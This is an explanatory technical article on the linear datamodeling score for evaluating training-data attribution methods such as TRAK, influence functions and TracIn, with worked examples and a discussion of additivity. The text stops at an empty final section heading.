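# The linear datamodeling score for evaluating training-data attribution

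## What the linear datamodeling score measures and where it came from

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example affects a given output of a trained machine-learning model. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method does this. An evaluator retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data, adds up the method's scores for the examples in each subset, and checks how closely the ranking of the subsets by these sums matches their ranking by the retrained models' outputs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced the LDS in *TRAK*, along with a new attribution method of the same name. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) describe the LDS as a standard metric in the field.

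Someone trains a neural network on n examples, such as the 50,000 labelled photographs of CIFAR-10, a common benchmark for classifying images into ten classes, and then shows it a new photograph, the query. A single number, the output, measures the network's behaviour on the query. It can be the loss or the log-odds margin log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. An attribution method takes the training set, the query and the choice of output, and returns an attribution score τᵢ for each training example i. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, debug models and decide which data to keep.

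To judge whether attribution scores are right, we first need to define what it means for training data to "affect" a model's output. The LDS uses a counterfactual definition, based on what the model would output on a query if it were trained on a particular subset of the data instead of all of it. Anyone with enough computing power can find this output for any one subset by training the model on that subset and running the query.

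### Datamodels

The name of the score and most of the idea come from *Datamodels*, by Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022). They fix the query and the training procedure and treat the retrained output as a function of the subset alone, apart from the randomness of training. With 50,000 examples there are 2^50,000 subsets, too many to tabulate this function, so they approximate it with a much simpler surrogate function called a datamodel. Its only input is a vector x of n zeros and ones that records which training examples are in the subset, so it doesn't use the content of the photographs.

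Finding a good surrogate is then an ordinary supervised learning problem, in which the subsets are the inputs and the retrained outputs are the labels. Ilyas and colleagues choose a linear function, with one weight wᵢ per training example (and a constant, omitted here). They draw m random subsets, each holding the same fraction α of the data, train a network on each, record the output fⱼ on the query for subset j, and choose the weights that

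minimize (1/m) Σⱼ (w·xⱼ − fⱼ)² + μ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The sum over j is the average squared error of the predictions. The other term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Its strength, μ, is chosen using held-out subsets. The penalty reflects the assumption that any one query depends on only a few training examples. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 retrained networks predicted the outputs for new subsets worse than a penalized fit to 10,000.

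Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor, so training them all would take about a week on a machine with eight. The same networks can be used for every query, since a trained network gives an output for any photograph. The linear fit was surprisingly close, for reasons that remain poorly understood.

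The fitted weight for example i is an attribution score, the amount by which including that example raises the predicted output. The datamodel's prediction for a subset is the sum of the weights of the examples in it. The LDS replaces the fitted weights with the scores from whichever attribution method is being evaluated and measures how good a datamodel those scores make.

### Why existing evaluations fell short

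Park and colleagues found fault with each of the usual ways of judging an attribution method. The simplest is to check whether the training examples that a method ranks highest for a query seem plausible. This is a reasonable sanity check, but it is subjective, and it favours methods that find examples resembling the query over those that find influential ones. In one experiment, they trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and removed 400 training examples, under half a percent of the data, chosen separately for each of 100 image-caption pairs. When they used TRAK to choose the examples, the normalized similarity that the retrained model assigned to the pair fell by 0.36, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation.

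A more objective approach is to treat the scores as estimates of a true quantity. One candidate is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when the model is retrained without one example. Another is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an example's marginal contribution over the groups it could join. Park and colleagues object that both require too much computation. Computing leave-one-out effects for a whole training set of n examples takes n retrainings, and Shapley values require at least as much computation.

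Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe a worse problem. The textbook leave-one-out effect assumes that training finds a unique best set of parameters, which is not true of neural networks. One can average over several training runs, but removing one example usually changes the output so little that the variation between runs hides the effect. For a large network, the supposed ground truth may therefore be impossible to measure reliably, even with a large compute budget. Leave-one-out comparisons are still used, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) lists them with the LDS as widely accepted counterfactual metrics.

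The remaining option is to test the scores on another task, such as finding mislabelled examples. Park and colleagues worry that the result then depends too much on the task. In the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, for example, a language model learns facts from a set of short abstracts, and an attribution method has to find the abstracts that state each fact. BM25, a standard text-search formula that doesn't use the model at all, scored highest, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 (the maximum is 1). TRAK scored 0.42, and TracIn, an older attribution method, scored 0.09.

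Park and colleagues then retrained the model with some abstracts removed. Removing the abstracts that TRAK had picked lowered accuracy on the facts in question by 34%. Removing BM25's picks lowered it by 10%, and removing the abstracts that the benchmark counts as correct answers lowered it by only 12%. The model could evidently learn many of the facts from elsewhere, perhaps by combining other facts, or from the form of a sentence (an abstract that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" may help with "Korean"). The experiment covers only 50 queries and one small model, and Park and colleagues were defending their own method. Still, the gap is wide, and the model need not have learned a fact from a text that states it, whatever the merits of TRAK.

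### The definition

If a method really measures how important each example is, Park and colleagues argue, it should also predict how the output changes when the training set does. Scores for single examples are not yet predictions about subsets, so the definition needs a rule for converting them. The rule is addition. For a subset S with inclusion vector x, the additive prediction is

g(S) = Σ τᵢ over the examples i in S = τ·x

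Park and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that nearly all attribution methods are already additive. Shapley values and linear datamodels are additive by construction. Influence functions are implicitly additive because they use a first-order approximation in the weights of the training examples, in which the effect of several changes is the sum of their individual effects.

The LDS compares these predictions with what happens on retraining. Take M random subsets S₁, S₂ and so on, each containing a fraction α of the training set. Write F(S) for the expected output on the query after training on S, that is, the average over training seeds, the random choices such as initialization and batch order that differ from run to run. For one query,

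LDS = Spearman correlation between g(Sⱼ) and F(Sⱼ), over j = 1, …, M

and the LDS of the method is the average of this number over all queries. The original definition has a single retrained output f in place of F, because Park and colleagues treat training as deterministic to keep the notation simple. In their experiments they average five runs on each of 100 subsets, and both Bae and colleagues and Vary and colleagues write the expectation into the definition itself.

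The correlation is computed across subsets, separately for each query, so a method gets no credit for predicting that some queries are easier than others. To score well, it must predict which training sets are good or bad for each query.

### Spearman and Pearson correlation

Both correlations take two lists of numbers and return a value between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired numbers follow a straight line, and is calculated by dividing the covariance of the two lists by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation after each number is replaced by its rank in its own list, so only the order matters.

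Suppose a method's additive predictions for four subsets are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the retrained outputs are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The predictions and outputs rank the subsets in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only about 0.89, because the outputs rise in equal steps while the predictions jump from 3 to 10. Swapping the two middle outputs would lower the Spearman correlation to 0.8.

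Neither correlation changes when all the scores are multiplied by a positive number, which is convenient because attribution methods produce scores in different units. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlations either, because all subsets have the same size and every additive prediction therefore moves by the same amount. A high LDS therefore does not mean that a method predicts the size of a change in the output. A method whose scores were all a hundred times too large would get the same LDS as one whose scores were exactly right.

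In practice the choice between the two correlations matters little. Vary and colleagues compared them in 220 settings, varying the dataset, the attribution method and the amount of averaging, and the difference never went much beyond 0.02. That is about what one would expect if predictions and outputs followed a joint normal distribution, in which case

Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2)

Published scores use Spearman correlation. Vary and colleagues derive their corrections for training noise using Pearson correlation, which is easier to work with algebraically because random noise enters a covariance and a variance in a simple way. They then convert the results to Spearman. A Pearson correlation of 0.50, for instance, becomes a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

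### Fitted datamodels as an oracle

Because the LDS tests how well summed scores predict the outputs of retrained models, one can do well on it by retraining on many subsets and fitting the scores that predict best. Ilyas and colleagues had already done this, and Park and colleagues accordingly call the fitted datamodel an "oracle" for the LDS.

Suppose that the expected output were linear in the inclusion vector, with true weights w. For random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson version of the LDS for a query would then equal the Pearson correlation between the scores τ and the weights w over the n training examples. A perfect score would require τ to match, up to scale and a constant, the true weights that the regression estimates.

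A fitted datamodel's LDS is a very strong reference point, but it is not guaranteed to be the maximum, so calling the datamodel an "oracle" is slightly generous. The regression minimizes a penalized squared error rather than a rank correlation, it uses a finite number of retrainings, and the true function may not be linear.

Fitting an accurate datamodel may take tens or hundreds of thousands of retrainings, because it has to estimate a separate weight for every training example. Testing a given set of attribution scores takes far fewer. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough, since the test only estimates a correlation for each query and then averages over many queries. For a wide range of models, it is therefore practical to compute an LDS but not to fit a datamodel, and attribution methods that need less compute compete in that range.

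Park and colleagues also compared the individual scores from such methods with the oracle's. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, they took the training examples with nonzero datamodel weight and computed the rank correlation between those weights and each method's scores. The correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 trained models, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. Even 0.26 is modest, though estimation error in the fitted weights must lower it.

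### The methods that the score compares

Datamodels are most closely related to empirical influences, which also require training many models on random subsets of the data. A training example's empirical influence is the average output of the models trained with it minus the average output of the models trained without it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, when each subset is a random half of the data and in the limit of many retrainings, these differences are proportional to the weights of a linear regression without the L1 penalty. With a realistic number of retrainings, the penalized regression predicted outputs considerably better.

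The other methods avoid mass retraining and work from gradients, the derivatives of a loss or an output with respect to the model's parameters.

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if the weight of one training example changed infinitesimally. The formula multiplies the gradient of the query's output by the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) and by the gradient of the training example's loss. For a large network, the inverse is the hardest part to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They also warn that influence functions describe the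 model's response only near its trained parameters and poorly match the results of retraining neural networks.

TracIn, introduced by Garima, Liu and colleagues in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), needs no Hessian. At each saved checkpoint of a training run, it takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, then sums these products, weighted by the learning rate. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the model through time, whereas earlier methods consider changes to the training set. The LDS therefore tests TracIn on the effect of changing the training set, which TracIn's definition does not directly address.

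TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a classical formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. It averages the results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. An optional last step sets small scores to zero. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues chose how many scores to keep by maximizing the LDS on the models that TRAK had already trained. This is legitimate because it requires no extra retraining, but it means they tuned TRAK to the metric introduced alongside it.

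SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, approximates the effect of an example on the whole course of training. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as statistically constant within each. This requires only a handful of checkpoints (six in their experiments), whereas differentiating through every optimization step would require storing all the intermediate parameters. Unlike influence functions, SOURCE does not assume that training has converged, and it can handle models trained on different datasets in successive stages.

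## Computing the score, step by step

Retraining accounts for nearly all the computation in an LDS. Once the retrained models exist, the score takes one matrix multiplication and some sorting, and the same models can be reused to test any number of attribution methods. Park and colleagues' protocol uses 100 subsets (M), five models per subset (R), half of the training data in each subset (α = 0.5) and 2,000 queries (Q). For CIFAR-10, this requires 500 networks, each trained on 25,000 photographs. Their timings for datamodels imply about half a minute per network on one A100 graphics processor, so all 500 would take roughly four hours. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives about 17.5 minutes per network and six days in total.

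### The procedure

The evaluator first draws M random subsets of the training set, each with exactly αn distinct examples. If αn is not a whole number, Bae and colleagues round it up. All queries and attribution methods use the same subsets, so the evaluator saves a list of the examples in each one.

On each subset, the evaluator trains R models that differ only in their training seed, with the same learning rate, number of epochs and other settings as the model under study. Deleting an example from the dataset leaves it out of training, but also shortens each epoch and changes which examples share a batch. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution library whose trainer can instead keep every example in place and multiply the loss of the excluded ones by zero, so the data order and batches don't change. This is closer to what influence functions assume, since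 their derivation treats removal as a change in an example's weight. The definition of the LDS allows either procedure, but they may give different retrained outputs, so anyone publishing a score should state which one they used.

Next, every model runs on every query. In the reference protocol, that yields a million outputs (500 models times 2,000 queries). Models trained on the same subset with different seeds give different outputs, so the evaluator averages their five outputs for each query. This leaves a table of 100 rows (subsets) and 2,000 columns (queries). The evaluator has to average the output itself. For example, if the output is the log-odds margin and two models give a query margins of 0 and 4, the mean is 2. Averaging their probabilities (0.5 and 0.982) and then converting to a margin gives only 1.05.

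When the margin is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability p of the correct class to exactly 1. The formula log(p/(1−p)) then gives infinity, and a single infinite value makes the average for its subset unusable. Computing the margin directly from the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, avoids this problem. The margin equals the logit of the correct class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits.

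The attribution method runs separately. It scores the full training set once for each query and never sees the subsets, so on CIFAR-10 it returns 50,000 × 2,000 scores, or 100 million. Let X be the matrix with one row per subset and one column per training example, holding a 1 where the subset contains the example and a 0 elsewhere. Let T be the matrix of scores, with one row per training example and one column per query. Then

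G = X·T

contains the additive prediction for every subset and query. It has the same shape as the table of averaged outputs, 100 by 2,000.

The last step is to compare the two tables column by column. For each query, the evaluator ranks the 100 predictions and the 100 averaged outputs, then computes the Spearman correlation between them. The LDS is the mean of the 2,000 correlations.

### A worked example

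Take a training set of four examples and a method that gives them the scores 3, 1, −1 and 0 for some query. With α = 0.5 there are only six possible subsets, so we can use them all. Suppose five models trained on examples 1 and 2 have margins of 1.8, 2.4, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.0 on the query, with a mean of 2.1. The table gives this mean and made-up means for the other five subsets, with rank 1 for the lowest value.

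| Subset | Additive prediction | Rank | Mean retrained output | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 + 1 = 4 | 6 | 2.1 | 6 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 4 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 4} | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |
| {3, 4} | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

When no two values in a list are equal, the Spearman correlation has a simple formula in terms of the rank differences d:

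Spearman = 1 − 6·Σd² / (M(M² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.886

The method places example 1 correctly, since the three subsets that contain it have the three highest outputs. Its two mistakes are swapping adjacent subsets in the ranking, {1, 3} with {1, 4} and {2, 3} with {3, 4}. If the correlation for a second query were 0.314, the LDS over the two queries would be 0.600.

Six subsets are far too few for a real evaluation. Of the 720 ways to order them, 12 would match the outputs at least this well, so random scores would do so about once in 60 tries.

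### A confidence interval from the subsets

Another random draw of subsets would have given a somewhat different score. Park and colleagues estimate this variation without training more models by using the bootstrap, a standard technique that approximates new samples by resampling the existing one. The evaluator draws M subsets with replacement from the original M, so some appear several times and others not at all. Using the same draw for every query, the evaluator recomputes the correlations and their mean. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting scores form a 95% confidence interval.

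In the worked example, one such draw might contain {1, 2} twice, {3, 4} twice, and {1, 4} and {2, 3} once each. The correlation for that draw is 0.818.

A subset's five models have to stay together in the resampling because their average is a single data point. Resampling the queries instead would not measure the effect of an unlucky draw of subsets, which can push many of the correlations in the same direction because all 2,000 queries share the same 500 models. The bootstrap over subsets treats the queries and the attribution scores as fixed. Its interval therefore leaves out the variation between runs of a method such as TRAK, whose scores depend on models that it trains itself.

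On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report 0.271 ± 0.004 for TRAK with 20 trained models, 0.056 ± 0.007 for TracIn and 0.037 ± 0.013 for influence functions. The interval for influence functions is the widest. Their implementation of that method was so slow that they computed its scores for only 50 to 100 queries rather than 2,000.

For two methods evaluated on the same models, bootstrapping the difference between their scores is better than computing a separate interval for each. Each draw uses the same subsets for both methods, so an unusual subset affects both scores and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Separate intervals may overlap even when one method beats the other in almost every draw.

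### Invariances and signs

Multiplying all of a method's scores by a positive number leaves its LDS unchanged. The multiplier can even differ from query to query, because the correlation is computed separately for each query. The LDS therefore doesn't measure how accurately a method compares a training example's importance across queries.

Adding a constant to every score is guaranteed to preserve the order of the predictions only if the subsets are all the same size. Suppose the evaluator instead flipped a coin to decide whether to include each training example. With the scores of the worked example, the prediction would be 3 for subset {1} and 0 for subset {2, 3, 4}. Adding 10 to every score would change these predictions to 13 and 30, reversing their order. Since models usually improve with more data, a method that gave every example a score of 1 would also get some credit just for counting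 examples. With subsets of a fixed size, that method's predictions are all equal, so it gets no credit.

Sign errors cause more trouble. The four scores sum to 3, so adding up the scores of the examples removed from a subset gives 3 minus the usual prediction. The six predictions become −1, 1, 0, 3, 2 and 4, and the correlation becomes −0.886. This mistake is easy to make because researchers define attribution scores in both directions. Bae and colleagues define the leave-one-out score as the output without the example minus the output with it, which is the effect of removal. Their formula for the LDS, however, sums the scores of the examples that remain. Taken literally, the two definitions would give perfect leave-one-out scores an LDS of −1 on a perfectly additive model, so one of them needs a minus sign.

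Measuring the loss instead of the margin also reverses the sign. The usual classification loss is −log p, which equals log(1 + e^(−f)) in terms of the margin f, so it falls as the margin rises. Measuring the effect of removing an example instead of including it reverses the sign again, so the two reversals cancel. Park and colleagues rely on this for their influence-function baseline, where the formula estimates how much the query's loss would rise if an example were removed, while the retrained outputs are margins.

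Using the loss instead of the margin as the model output exactly reverses the ranking of the subsets when each subset has one model, but only approximately when outputs are averaged over several models. Suppose two runs on one subset give margins of 0 and 4, and two runs on another both give 1.5. The first subset has the higher mean margin (2 against 1.5) but also the higher mean loss (0.36 against 0.20), because the loss at a margin of 0 is so large. Changing the output can therefore change the size of an LDS as well as its sign.

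A quick way to check the sign is to use a few training examples as queries. If the output is a margin and the predictions sum over retained examples, each example's score for itself should be positive, because training on an example should raise the model's margin on it. A clearly negative LDS over many queries also suggests a sign error, since scores unrelated to the outputs would give an LDS near zero.

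The evaluator has to fix the sign once for all queries, based on the definitions, rather than take the absolute value of each query's correlation. With 100 subsets, the correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its absolute value averages about 0.08. With absolute values, random scores would therefore average higher than the 0.056 that TracIn scored on CIFAR-10.

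### Separate subsets for tuning

Many attribution methods have settings, and the LDS is an obvious way to choose them. TRAK's optional last step, soft thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any score that would cross it. Park and colleagues choose the amount so that every query keeps the same number of nonzero scores. If they had tuned that number on the evaluation subsets, the final score would have partly measured how well the setting fitted those subsets. On CIFAR-10 they avoided this by tuning on TRAK's own models, though only when there were at least 20 models. On ImageNet they didn't tune the number and kept 1,000 scores per query, a little below the average of 1,300 training photographs per class. Soft thresholding didn't help on their two binary tasks.

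Tuning on the evaluation subsets does more harm when it involves more choices. Choosing one setting for all 2,000 queries inflates the score only a little, because chance correlations mostly average out across queries. Choosing a setting separately for each query inflates it far more. If someone tried ten settings per query on 100 subsets and kept the best, the best correlation would average about 0.15 even if the ten predictions were unrelated to the outputs and to one another. Real settings give similar predictions, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

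Datamodels always need to be evaluated on subsets that were not used to fit them. A linear regression with 50,000 weights and no penalty can exactly reproduce the outputs of models trained on 100 subsets, so its LDS on those subsets would be 1 even if the weights were useless for predicting outputs on other subsets.

The same concern applies, more mildly, to designing a method. Park and colleagues tested TRAK mainly on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, while developing it. They left a theoretically motivated term out of its formula because including it lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.403. That drop is much too large to be due to the random choice of subsets, but TRAK's scores on other datasets are still better evidence for the method than its score on CIFAR-2.

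### Ties and pooling

The short formula for the Spearman correlation fails when predictions tie, which is most likely for methods that set most of their scores to zero. For example, soft thresholding by 1 turns the scores 3, 1, −1 and 0 into 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the six predictions become 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The evaluator should give tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, here 5 for the three higher predictions and 2 for the three lower ones, and then compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The result is 0.878, whereas the short formula gives 0.886.

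A worse error is to compute ranks as positions in the sorted list, which breaks ties by the order in which the subsets appear. The correlation is then 0.714 with the subsets in the table's order and 0.829 with that order reversed. The bootstrap also needs proper handling of ties, since every draw repeats some subsets.

If all the predictions for a query are equal, the correlation is undefined, and many programs return an error value. Counting the correlation as zero is fairer than dropping the query from the average, which would reward a method for giving no answer on hard queries.

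It is a mistake to pool all queries into one list and compute a single correlation. Consider two queries and three subsets. For an easy query, the outputs are 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 and the predictions are 10, 9 and 8. For a hard one, the outputs are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1. The method ranks the subsets backwards for both queries, so its LDS is −1. The correlation over the pooled list of six is +0.54, only because the outputs and predictions are both higher for the easy query.

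### Library support

Several open-source libraries carry out parts of this procedure. According to Quirke and colleagues, Bergson and dattri have a built-in LDS evaluation, but Kronfluence, a widely used implementation of EK-FAC influence functions, does not. Of the three, only dattri includes a benchmark suite. The suite covers images, audio and text, uses models no larger than the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and suits small-scale comparisons between methods.

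The quanda library is the most convenient option for someone who doesn't want to retrain anything. According to its *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* guide, users can download ready-made benchmarks for four datasets, including CIFAR and QNLI (a text-classification task), each with a main model and 100 models trained on random subsets. The guide recommends computing the subset models' outputs once and storing them, since they don't depend on the attribution method. For new benchmarks, quanda can train each subset model as a separate job, so a cluster can run them in parallel. It can also compute the LDS for attribution methods from other libraries, including TRAK, dattri and Kronfluence. The ready-made benchmarks have only one model per subset, whereas Park and colleagues average five. The extra noise tends to lower the scores, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from the reference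 protocol.

Bergson's command for the LDS is `bergson validate`, which tests summed scores against hundreds of retrainings. Quirke and colleagues used it to check their own implementations on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. EK-FAC influence functions scored 0.257 ± 0.015 and SOURCE scored 0.387 ± 0.039, comparable to earlier published results. They also report Pearson correlations, including 0.431 for SOURCE. The 0.04 difference between the two SOURCE values is about twice the largest difference Vary and colleagues found, so the choice of correlation can matter more than Vary and colleagues' comparison suggests.

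Banks of retrained models can also be downloaded. EleutherAI's *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k* contains 100 GPT-2 models, each fine-tuned on about 8,000 chunks of text with a random 1% held out, and comes with 50 queries. A natural approach here is to add up the scores of the roughly 80 missing chunks and compare the sum with the loss. Summing over removed rather than kept examples reverses the sign of the correlation, and using the loss reverses it again, so a good method still gets a positive score.

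Bergson's *Evaluation* page offers a substitute, `bergson recall`, for models too large to retrain many times. It measures how well a method retrieves the training texts that logically entail a given fact from a synthetic set. This takes much less compute, but it has the same weakness as the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, since a model may not have learned a fact from the texts that entail it.

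## What additivity assumes and how the choice of model output affects it

An additive prediction gives each training example a fixed effect on the output. Stated exactly, the assumption is that the expected output on a query has the form

F(S) = b + Σ τᵢ over the examples i in S

for some constant b. Adding example i to a training set that lacks it then always changes F by τᵢ, whatever else the set contains. It follows that for any two examples i and j outside S,

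F(S with i and j) − F(S with i) − F(S with j) + F(S) = 0

When this quantity is not zero, i and j interact.

The LDS tests a slightly weaker condition than additivity. Its subsets all have the same size, so it is enough that replacing example j with example i always changes F by τᵢ − τⱼ. Spearman correlation also uses only ranks, so it is enough for some increasing function of F to be additive. For example, if F were the exponential of a sum of scores, nearly every pair of examples would interact, but the sums would still rank the subsets perfectly.

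### Where attribution methods assume additivity

Linear datamodels are additive by construction, whereas influence functions become additive through a Taylor expansion. Give each training example a weight, 1 if it is in the training set and 0 if it is not, and treat F as a smooth function of all the weights. Starting from the full training set and removing a group R changes the output to approximately

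F(full) − Σᵢ ∂F/∂wᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂²F/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

where i and j run over the members of R. Influence functions stop after the first sum, which has one term per example. The double sum contains the interactions, in the terms where i and j differ. Basu and colleagues kept these second-order terms in a 2020 paper and, according to Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, got better predictions than with first-order influence functions. The price is that the result is no longer a list with one score per example.

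Park and colleagues say that Shapley values take additivity as an axiom, but the Shapley axiom of that name is about adding two output functions together, not adding up the effects of examples. Shapley values do guarantee that the scores of the whole training set sum to the difference in model output between training on everything and training on nothing. For a subset, the sum of the scores can be far from the true change.

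Summing a method's scores makes the prediction additive, however the method computes them. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, point out that this applies to influence functions, TracIn and TRAK whenever their scores stay fixed across subsets, as the LDS requires. Recalculating the scores for each new training set could capture interactions between training examples, but the definition of the LDS excludes such scores.

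### An output that no additive scores can predict

Heidari and colleagues give a case with four training examples in which additivity fails completely. The output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of examples 1 and 2 and at least one of examples 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Of the six subsets of size two, {1, 2} and {3, 4} have output 0 and the other four have output 1.

Example 1 belongs to three of these subsets, with outputs 0, 1 and 1, so the average output with it is 2/3. The three subsets without it also average 2/3. The same is true of the other examples, so a linear regression gives all four the same weight and predicts 2/3 for every subset. The Shapley values are also equal, at 1/4 each, and sum to 1/2 for every subset. Both methods therefore make constant predictions, whose rank correlation with the output is undefined, even though the subset determines the output exactly. A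 datamodel that learned the rule and predicted the output directly would have a correlation of 1.

Every choice of scores, equal or unequal, gives a Spearman correlation that is zero or undefined. The predictions for a subset and its complement always add up to the sum of all four scores. The two subsets with output 0 are complements, so their average prediction is half that sum. The other four subsets form two complementary pairs, so their average prediction is the same. The same argument works for ranks.

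### Duplicated and complementary data

Examples 1 and 2 behave like duplicates, since having both is no better than having one. The two pairs are complementary, since neither is useful without the other. Real training sets contain both kinds of interaction. Near-identical photographs can substitute for each other. As an example of complementary data, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that is asked which country has the largest pyramid and could answer by combining a text that places the pyramid in Giza with another that places Giza in Egypt.

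Duplicates are a particular problem for leave-one-out effects. In the four-example case, removing any single example from the full training set changes nothing, so all four scores are zero. This is one reason TRAK uses models trained on random subsets of the data instead of all of it. A random half often contains one duplicate without the other, so its effect can be measured.

The complete failure above also depends on those four examples being the whole training set. In a larger set, a single interaction between two duplicate or complementary examples makes additive predictions worse but not useless. If only two of 50,000 examples mattered for a query, and they were exact duplicates, the output would be 1 whenever a subset contained either. A random half of the training set would include each of them almost independently, so giving both the same positive score would explain two thirds of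 the variance across subsets. The figure is the same for two complementary examples that work only together.

### The limit on every method's score

The share of variance that additive predictions can explain limits the correlation that any attribution method can reach. Let A be the best additive prediction of F in the least-squares sense, over random subsets of the size used in the evaluation. The remainder F − A is uncorrelated with every additive prediction, because otherwise a better one would exist. For any method's prediction g, it follows that

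Pearson(g, F) = Pearson(g, A) × √R²

where R² is the variance of A divided by the variance of F. Even a method whose predictions matched A perfectly would reach only √R². With two thirds of the variance additive, the limit is 0.82, and with half it is 0.71. Randomness in retraining imposes a separate limit on top of this one.

Park and colleagues also warn, without the formula, that every method's score is limited when a linear function of the training examples approximates the model output poorly. For a single query, the factor √R² is the same for all methods, so it lowers their scores without changing their order. In an average over queries, those with nearly additive outputs affect the comparison more, because the methods' scores can differ more on them.

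### Measuring the best linear fit with harmonic analysis

Estimating R² by fitting a datamodel takes a lot of compute. Saunshi and colleagues found a method that takes less, using harmonic analysis, which splits a function of many two-valued variables into parts that depend on one variable, two variables and so on.

They include each training example in a subset independently with probability p, and code it as +1 if it is in and −1 if it is out. With p = 0.5, any function of the subset is a sum of terms, one for every possible group of examples, and each term is a coefficient times the product of the group's codes. (For other values of p, one first rescales the codes to have mean 0 and variance 1.) These terms are uncorrelated, so their squared coefficients add up to the mean squared output. Let B₀ be the squared coefficient of the constant term, B₁ the total for single examples, B₂ the total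 for pairs, and so on. The best linear datamodel keeps only the constant and the single-example terms. Its mean squared error is therefore B₂ + B₃ + …, and

R² = B₁ / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + …)

For the four-example output with p = 0.5, the parts are as follows.

| Terms | Part of the mean squared output |
|---|---|
| Constant (B₀) | 81/256 |
| Single examples (B₁) | 36/256 |
| Pairs (B₂) | 22/256 |
| Triples (B₃) | 4/256 |
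| All four (B₄) | 1/256 |

R² is 36/63, or 0.57. This would be roughly right if the four examples belonged to a large training set in which nothing else mattered, and the correlation could then be at most 0.76.

Saunshi and colleagues also show that, for any p, each weight in the best linear datamodel equals the average effect of adding the corresponding training example to a random subset. Ilyas and colleagues had proved this only for p = 0.5. Adding an L1 penalty soft-thresholds these weights.

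To estimate the B's without fitting any weights, they train models on pairs of overlapping subsets. For a chosen number ρ between 0 and 1, they draw one subset at random and make a second by keeping each example's status with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. They train a model on each, multiply the two outputs on the query, and average the product over many pairs. This average is

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

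The average is B₀ at ρ = 0, where the subsets are unrelated, and the sum of all the B's at ρ = 1, where they are identical. The two models still need separate training seeds at ρ = 1, or seed noise would inflate the total. Fitting a quadratic to h at a few small values of ρ gives B₀ and B₁, and subtracting these from the total gives the error of the best linear fit.

The number of models needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε³ and doesn't depend on n, the number of training examples, whereas ordinary regression may need a number proportional to n/ε². The estimates are still rough in practice. When Saunshi and colleagues changed the smallest nonzero ρ from 0.05 to 0.1, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of estimates was only about 0.8.

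For almost half of 1,000 test examples, they estimated that the error of the best linear fit was below 10% of the mean squared output. This doesn't establish that the variation across subsets is mostly additive, because the mean squared output includes B₀, the squared average output, which is unrelated to that variation. Suppose a query had an average margin of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across subsets, with all the variation due to interactions. The error would be about 1% of the mean squared output, but R² would be zero.

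The same denominator also complicates their finding that the linear fit is best when models are confidently right or wrong about a query and worst near the decision boundary. The average margin is close to zero near the boundary, so the error is divided by a smaller number. The method would be a better guide to the attainable LDS if B₀ were subtracted from the total before dividing.

### Evidence from retrained networks

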